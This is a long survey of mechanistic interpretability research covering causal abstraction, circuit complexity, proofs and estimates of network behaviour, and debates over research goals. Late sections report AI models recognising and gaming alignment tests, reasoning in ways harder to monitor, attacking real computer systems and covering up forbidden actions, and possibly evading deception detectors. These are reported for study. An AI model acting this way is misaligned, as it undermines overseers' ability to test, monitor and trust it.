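Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five fairly mild conditions, every network matches every algorithm for its task if φ can be any invertible function. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

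Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because φ can compute the algorithm itself. Different inputs always produce different activations, so φ can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables from it and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ only has to return an activation vector that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm specifies.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. On the pairs task, they used a small three-layer network. Rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps B₁ and B₂ separate there. With nonlinear maps, swap accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which first copies the first object, accuracy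 stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small for it.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached perfect swap accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model started to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect before the first step and throughout training.

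Linear maps behaved very differently. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

### Why linear maps are not a complete solution

Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test informative again. A linear map cannot act as a lookup table, so if one passes the test, the network must already have done most of the computation. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. If no linear map works, the network may lack the variable or store it nonlinearly, as small recurrent networks do when they mark a token's position by the size of a vector.

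More complex maps could detect the second case, but nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map can be before the map, rather than the network, supplies the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They point out that researchers who train probes faced the same trade-off and never resolved it.

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a language model chooses "are" when a number n is positive and "is" when it is negative. The model also has a neuron g that is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but this neuron has no outgoing connections. The activations (g, n) are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", so the model correctly chooses "is" for both. Copying only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from "the woman" to "the man" adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the model chooses "are". The subject's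 gender seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on the output.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A second case is more worrying because the result looked plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a direction that behaved like a carry. Setting the carry to zero should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps along this direction usually had the predicted effect. But when they deleted both coordinates, the model's accuracy at addition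 fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Addition in the model therefore hardly depends on them, unless other parts compensated for the loss. The same method could also shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry would never do.

These results weaken a common kind of evidence in interpretability, which is that changing a supposed variable alters the output as predicted. This shows that the variable can control the output, but the model may not normally use it that way. Deleting the variable, as in the carry experiment, is a useful second check.

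### Prediction as a stricter test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues but don't think it refutes causal abstraction. In their view, even a strange mapping gives real control over the network, so it is reasonable to say the network implements the algorithm. But saying this may explain little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs.

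If a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces really computes B₁ and B₂, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models by Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, for example with prices in a different currency.

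An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. Their nonlinear maps worked on test sentences with names seen in training, but failed when all the names were new. Testing predictions on new inputs can therefore expose a map that has merely fitted its examples, if the inputs differ enough from those examples. Someone still has to decide how much they must differ, and no finite set of tests covers every input.

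Even a mapping that predicts well may not be the only one. Take the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it as

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a),

and another two can compute it as

ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1).

Suppose a network contains all four neurons, averages the two results and answers yes if the average is above 0.25. Deleting either pair of neurons changes none of its answers, because the other pair still contributes 0.5 when the answer should be yes and 0 when it should be no. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit could therefore report either pair, but someone who deleted that pair to remove the behaviour would leave it intact.

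Méloux and others found such ambiguities in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms passed the swap test on the same network. A single algorithm could also match several subspaces of the activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not alone determine where a network represents each variable. A unique explanation may not always be necessary. If two explanations make the same correct predictions, an engineer can use either one, but researchers should then be careful about calling either one *the* mechanism.

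### Questions that take too long to answer

An ordinary computer takes about a second to calculate the largest factor by which a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network, the comparable question is whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve it quickly for every network.

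A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and a network computes

f(x, y) = [1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)] + [1 − ReLU(x + y − 1)] + |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|.

Each absolute value uses two ReLU neurons and reaches 1 only when its input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the first bracket is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second is 1 if at least one input is 0. The output can therefore reach 4 only if x and y are each 0 or 1 and satisfy both of these logical conditions. It is 4 at (1, 0), 3 at (1, 1) and 2 at (½, ½).

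The same construction works for puzzles with hundreds of inputs and conditions that each involve three of them. Finding the network's largest output then means solving the puzzle. With 300 inputs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of zeros and ones, and every known method needs a search that grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. But checking a proposed solution is easy. Once we know which neurons are active, the network is linear, and standard methods can find its largest output with those neurons active.

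In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to answer questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, such as what is the smallest part of a network that reproduces a behaviour. Many of these questions are intractable in the worst case, and some remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found less ambitious versions that computers can answer efficiently.

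These results do not settle whether trained networks are hard to analyse. A hardness proof only has to show that some networks are difficult, and it usually does this by building a network around a logic puzzle. Gradient descent may rarely produce such networks. For example, the ReLU networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained had far fewer linear regions than the maximum. Researchers can also accept a good answer instead of the best one. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement by ranking neurons, without proving that no smaller circuit exists.

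Training could produce a network that is hard to analyse without anyone intending it, and someone who wants to hide a behaviour could build one deliberately. The theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, so any practical method has to rely on some property of the networks it analyses.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability might identify such a property. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to shorten proofs about their accuracy. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers, and had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 models they trained were right on an average of 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

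The head uses a simple mechanism, attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. For the input 60, 58, 58 and 58, about 80% of the attention goes to 60. Linear algebra makes this structure visible, since the matrix that sets how much attention each number receives has one mode with a strength of about 7,800, while the next strongest is about 13.

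Running the model on every input proves its accuracy without any explanation, but the cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Gross and colleagues compared this with proofs that use more and more of the mechanism:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
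| Also bound parts of the calculation separately | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Suppose an input contains a largest number, a last number and two others. If neither of the others could cause an error by filling both remaining places, a mixture of the two can't cause one either, so the proof only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other at a time. This takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input, and the guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

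The third proof finds the worst case for each part of the calculation separately and adds the results. This takes less computation than checking all combinations of three numbers, but the worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose one part of a score is −y and another is y plus a small amount that depends on z, where y is either 0 or 10. The first part is lowest when y is 10, at −10, and the second is lowest when y is 0, at about 0. Adding these gives a bound of about −10, even though the score is always close to zero.

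An explanation can prevent this mistake. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first part before looking for the worst cases, so that the large terms cancel. Without this step, the third proof guarantees 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

The parts of the network that an explanation leaves out are harder to handle in a proof. Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix in the attention calculation with a simple approximation that keeps only its strongest mode. The errors were small, and in the real model they did not reinforce one another. But no one could explain why, so the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

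The gap between typical and worst-case error grows quickly with the number of errors. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, but if they all have the same sign, it is 100. In deep networks, the worst-case factors also multiply from layer to layer, as operator norms do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise stays small.

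Proofs are nevertheless a strict test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to grade explanations found by other methods, where the guarantee measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models whose attention matrix was closer to a single mode. A complicated alignment map that had memorised the right answers would probably do badly on this test, because the proof would also have to verify everything the map does.

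The method is still far from useful for language models. Gross and colleagues confirmed that it worked on 604 more models with other input lengths, but all had a single layer. They did not find a short proof for the step that copies the number, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs.

### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this work on proofs, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now aims for estimates instead of guarantees. A heuristic estimate treats errors as unrelated unless there is evidence that they are connected, so it would put the sum of those 10,000 errors at about 1, not 100. The estimate could be wrong, but it can still be useful when nobody can rule out an unlikely coincidence.

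Such an estimate has to compete with running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Eric says in *ARC progress update* that ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around beating this method. ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes it as the claim that a mechanistic algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well.

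Rare behaviour is the main reason to want estimates of what a model does based on its weights. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. An estimate based on the weights could, in principle, still detect the risk.

ARC's most recent theoretical results concern wide networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any inputs. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating the same average from 10,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.006.

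In a wide random network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum again roughly follows a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. Because the match is only approximate, Wu and colleagues also track cumulants. The first two cumulants of a distribution are its mean and variance, and the higher ones measure how far it departs from a bell curve. The researchers showed in theory and in experiments that this method beats random sampling when the network is wide enough. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports estimating low probabilities and training a network with such estimates.

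The same approach has worked on some problems that are extremely hard in the worst case. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC reports estimates competitive with sampling for the number of solutions to random logic puzzles with three variables per condition. Hardness proofs for networks typically rely on puzzles of this type. But estimating the number of solutions to a random puzzle is much easier than finding an exact answer for every puzzle.

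These methods don't yet apply to trained networks because they rely on the weights being random. Training creates connections between weights, which the estimates would have to take into account. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes an ARC contest that offers more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimation methods.

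### Is some of the computation irreducible?

Some networks might have no explanation much shorter than the network itself. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argued for a version of this view in 2024. He argued that training finds pieces of complicated computation that happen to fit together and produce the right results, rather than assembling a mechanism from understandable parts. The process is somewhat like building a wall from irregular stones.

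Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its result effectively requires carrying out every step. Repeated multiplication by a matrix can have a shortcut. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the vector (1, 1) a thousand times multiplies the vector by 3¹⁰⁰⁰, so we don't need to calculate the 999 results in between. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, in which each cell in a row turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. It produces a pattern that looks random, even though the rule fits on one line.

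The mechanisms that researchers have recovered are evidence against the strongest version of Wolfram's claim. The network that adds modulo 113 works largely by rotating around five circles. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, running every input takes millions of times more computation than a proof that uses their structure. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to have no simple algorithm until researchers put the numbers in a different order, so a failure to find structure is weak evidence that none exists.

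However, researchers chose these tasks partly because they have short solutions. No one knows a short algorithm for continuing an arbitrary web page, so there is less reason to expect a short explanation of a network that does it. Explanations of large language models also leave out much more. In one attribution graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms. The small errors in the proofs of Gross and colleagues are further evidence that explanations are incomplete, since they occurred even in a model whose main mechanism was clear. These findings fit a weaker version of the claim, that networks combine mechanisms people can describe with a remainder they cannot. But the remainder could be structure that researchers have not found yet.

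Some computation in language models is probably irreducible because the task itself is irreducible. A model that can follow instructions step by step could work through Rule 30 in its written output. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, there is no shortcut for predicting the model's answer either. The mechanism that applies the rule could still be easy to understand.

Irreducible details also don't rule out useful predictions. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and it might be possible to predict a network's average loss without tracking each of its computations. This is less likely to work for a rare failure, which may depend on details that an average leaves out.

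ARC has proposed a conjecture that is more optimistic than Wolfram's view. Roughly, if a circuit of logic gates has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit, there should be a reasonably short explanation that a computer can use to recognise the circuit as special. A trained network's accuracy would be such a coincidence if its weights were random. But even if the conjecture is true and extends to neural networks, it implies only that a computer could check the explanation. Finding the explanation could still be intractable, and a person might not be able to understand it.

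## What kind of science researchers expect

Nobody knows how much of a trained network has a short explanation, so researchers choose their goals without knowing which are achievable. Theorists who study training hope for a science like physics. Some interpretability researchers want a complete account of a network's mechanisms, while others would settle for partial knowledge that solves a practical problem soon.

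### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. Mechanics describes how forces move objects, and gradients similarly move parameters during training until they settle in a low region of the loss. They compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator, a simple system that physicists can solve exactly. They compare scaling laws to regularities such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers knew for decades before Newton derived them from a theory of gravity.

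Simon and colleagues want the theory to start from the training rule and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. It should eventually reduce the need to tune training settings, help engineers design data sets and support work on AI safety. But it would predict averages without guaranteeing worst cases, and it would leave out most of the detail, because a complete description would be as complex as the network itself. They leave the mechanisms inside networks to interpretability, which they compare to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. Theorists could explain how mechanisms form, as Yang and colleagues did when they explained how concepts become directions in a simple linear network, and interpretability researchers could find new phenomena for theorists to explain.

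*Quick Paper Review*, a post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, argues that they make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. According to the reviewer, theorists have mostly explained what experiments had already shown. The main exception is μP, the method for choosing learning rates at different widths, but engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers who work on language models told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them.

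This criticism is partly about who gets the credit. Toy models are a central method of learning mechanics, so a rule derived from a small linear network is a success for the programme. But one well-known application is weak evidence for a theory meant to guide engineering in general.

The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics could never reveal the algorithm inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues don't claim it could. The objection applies mainly to their title, where they promise a theory of deep learning, because a theory of training would cover only part of that subject.

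A commenter on the review suspects instead that the missing piece is a theory of data, because the theory of learning has become sophisticated but still explains little about the largest models. Almost any collection of molecules can behave like a gas, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the flaws in that piece. A language model's abilities might likewise depend on the details of its data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

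The reviewer replies that this was already clear in 2016, when experiments showed that networks can memorise random labels. This meant that no theory could explain why networks generalise without referring to what they are trained to learn. The reviewer adds that data cannot be the whole explanation either, since a rock exposed to the same data learns nothing, and asks why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of learning has been.

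Simon and colleagues consider the two kinds of theory complementary. The best prediction of a scaling exponent so far supports this view, since it needed both measurements of text and an assumption about how networks learn.

### Reading the weights like a program

The argument that a trained network can be understood completely starts from the fact that it has a finite number of weights. Nobody can understand a language model by going through its inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that ordinary software has the same problem. Engineers can still work out what a compiled program does by reading its instructions, even though compiling has removed the names of its variables. In this analogy, a network's weights are the instructions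 and its activations are the memory. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters when Olah wrote, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and engineers can often understand them.

An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little until we know what x and y stand for. Olah therefore considers the central task to be splitting the activations into parts with separate meanings, which explains why so much interpretability research is about features and neurons. Olah expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and does not expect the result to be short or simple.

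The analogy is weaker in that programmers write operating systems in pieces that other programmers are supposed to understand, while ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being understandable. A finite description can also be very hard to analyse, as the hardness results for ReLU networks show. Olah's argument removes one reason to think full understanding is impossible, but it does not show that researchers can achieve it.

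Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers should try to understand neural networks fully. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a little information and can mislead. A proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. A programmer who knows why a fix works has a better chance of noticing when the reason no longer applies than one who just changed settings until the program worked.

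Gao's evidence of progress comes from a task in which a model has to choose the right name, as in the sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango. In 2022, researchers explained this behaviour in an existing model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. The circuit had over 1,500 channels, 64 per head, and left out the MLP layers. Gao and co-workers have since trained models with sparse connections, in which about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao notes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team built the new models to be easier to interpret. Neurons and connections picked at random from these models are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits.

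Progress on the whole problem is harder to see. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao hopes they can work up to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and apply what they learn to GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

One commenter thinks fully understanding a model is unrealistic, even if the goal is relaxed. To answer any question about a model, a person would have to know all the detail it has absorbed from the world, which is too much for anyone. Looking things up doesn't solve the problem, because the person still has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. A good argument that falls short of proof would be a more realistic goal, but even that is hard to make because when researchers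 delete some components of a network, others often compensate. The commenter asks what still distinguishes the ambitious approach from the pragmatic one once the goal has been relaxed this far.

Another commenter answers that detecting a behaviour and understanding its mechanism differ in how well they hold up once engineers act on the results. Suppose engineers keep changing a model until a detector for deceptive behaviour finds nothing. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them in a way the detector misses. Engineers who understood the mechanism could correct the cause, and they might be less likely to miss any deception that remained. This is a good reason to want full understanding, but nobody has a complete explanation of a large model with which to test the argument. The same commenter says current research looks promising only if one allows for perhaps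 ten years of work and a lot of help from AI.

### The assumption that networks are understandable

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) identifies the assumption behind these expectations, which is that a network that does well on new inputs must contain something more compact than a list of answers. To do well on new inputs, the network must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible.

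A compact description can still be incomprehensible. A zip file, for example, contains the same information as the original files, but reading it doesn't help anyone understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a sufficiently general intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

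The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. A concept is alien only if no translation into human terms would work. A concept people don't have yet isn't necessarily alien, since they might learn it with effort or a good explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but they suggest a possible basis for such an argument. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps people with enough time, notes and tools could similarly understand any intelligence of a comparable kind. The analogy is incomplete because someone could simulate a small network by doing every multiplication by hand and still not understand why it gives the right answer.

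The evidence so far supports the weak form for some small networks, such as the one that adds numbers on circles. The question is still open for large models, even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function. For example, the error terms in attribution graphs could contain alien concepts or ordinary ones that the transcoder missed. Even if the principle is true and an understandable explanation exists, people may be unable to find it.

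Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They see networks as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and they doubt that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working top-down, starting with patterns across many activations instead of single neurons and circuits. Olah's comparison with operating systems partly answers this. No engineer can briefly explain a whole operating system, but engineers can look up and understand the part they need. This works only if the parts can be understood separately, which is far less certain for networks.

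### Settling for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described progress as disappointing, both in its own work and elsewhere. The errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made experiments hard to interpret. Models had begun to reason at length and use external tools, so explaining how a model chooses one token covered less of what it does. They had also started to show behaviour worth studying for safety reasons, such as recognising when they were being tested.

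The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, looks for a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. This approach came partly from its work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024, the team spent months reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error but could not say how much the reduction mattered. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

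Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. Interpretability researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a vector associated with being tested, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. But subtracting a vector can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says telling these apart from the intended effect is a core difficulty in such work.

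*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, largely agrees with the new approach but warns that a researcher might not notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. Google DeepMind gives this example itself and advises researchers to attack their own proxy tasks regularly, but according to the review, it doesn't say who should do this, when or how. The problem is similar to Gao's worry about fixes that work for unknown reasons.

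Anthropic's interpretability team, which built the attribution graphs, has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

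One of Anthropic's newer tools gives researchers a partial understanding of a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a written description and another to rebuild the vector from the text alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but these may be false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

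These changes don't mean the companies have given up on full understanding. Google DeepMind calls full understanding one bet among several and does not want all work toward it to stop. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

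### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Theorists could win over their critics by predicting something useful about a large model before anyone trains it. Researchers could test whether a detector still works after engineers have trained models against it, and whether explanations of small models help them explain larger ones faster. It is harder to test whether a model uses alien concepts, because researchers who can't explain what it is doing may have missed a good explanation.

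Such tests need better statistics than the field often uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Likewise, if a researcher searches 30 million features in a network with a test that gives a false positive once in a million, about 30 will pass by luck. Méloux and colleagues note that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

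Researchers disagree about what counts as understanding, and better statistics would not settle the question. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would measure how completely and faithfully an explanation accounts for the network. They could therefore agree on every measurement from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment and still judge it differently. For Google DeepMind, it was a success because the researchers repaired a broken test. By Gao's standard, the researchers still don't understand the behaviour, because they can't say why the fix worked or when it will fail. Simon and colleagues could predict a model's average loss very accurately and still meet neither standard.

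Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it, so no single standard can be right for everyone. An engineer who wants to steer a model can work with an explanation that leaves out most of the detail, but someone who has to guarantee that the model will never take a certain action needs a far more precise one.

The choice also depends on how much time researchers expect to have. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that very advanced AI will arrive within two to five. A researcher who expects such AI to take much longer could accept all of the team's evidence and still reasonably choose to work on full reverse-engineering.
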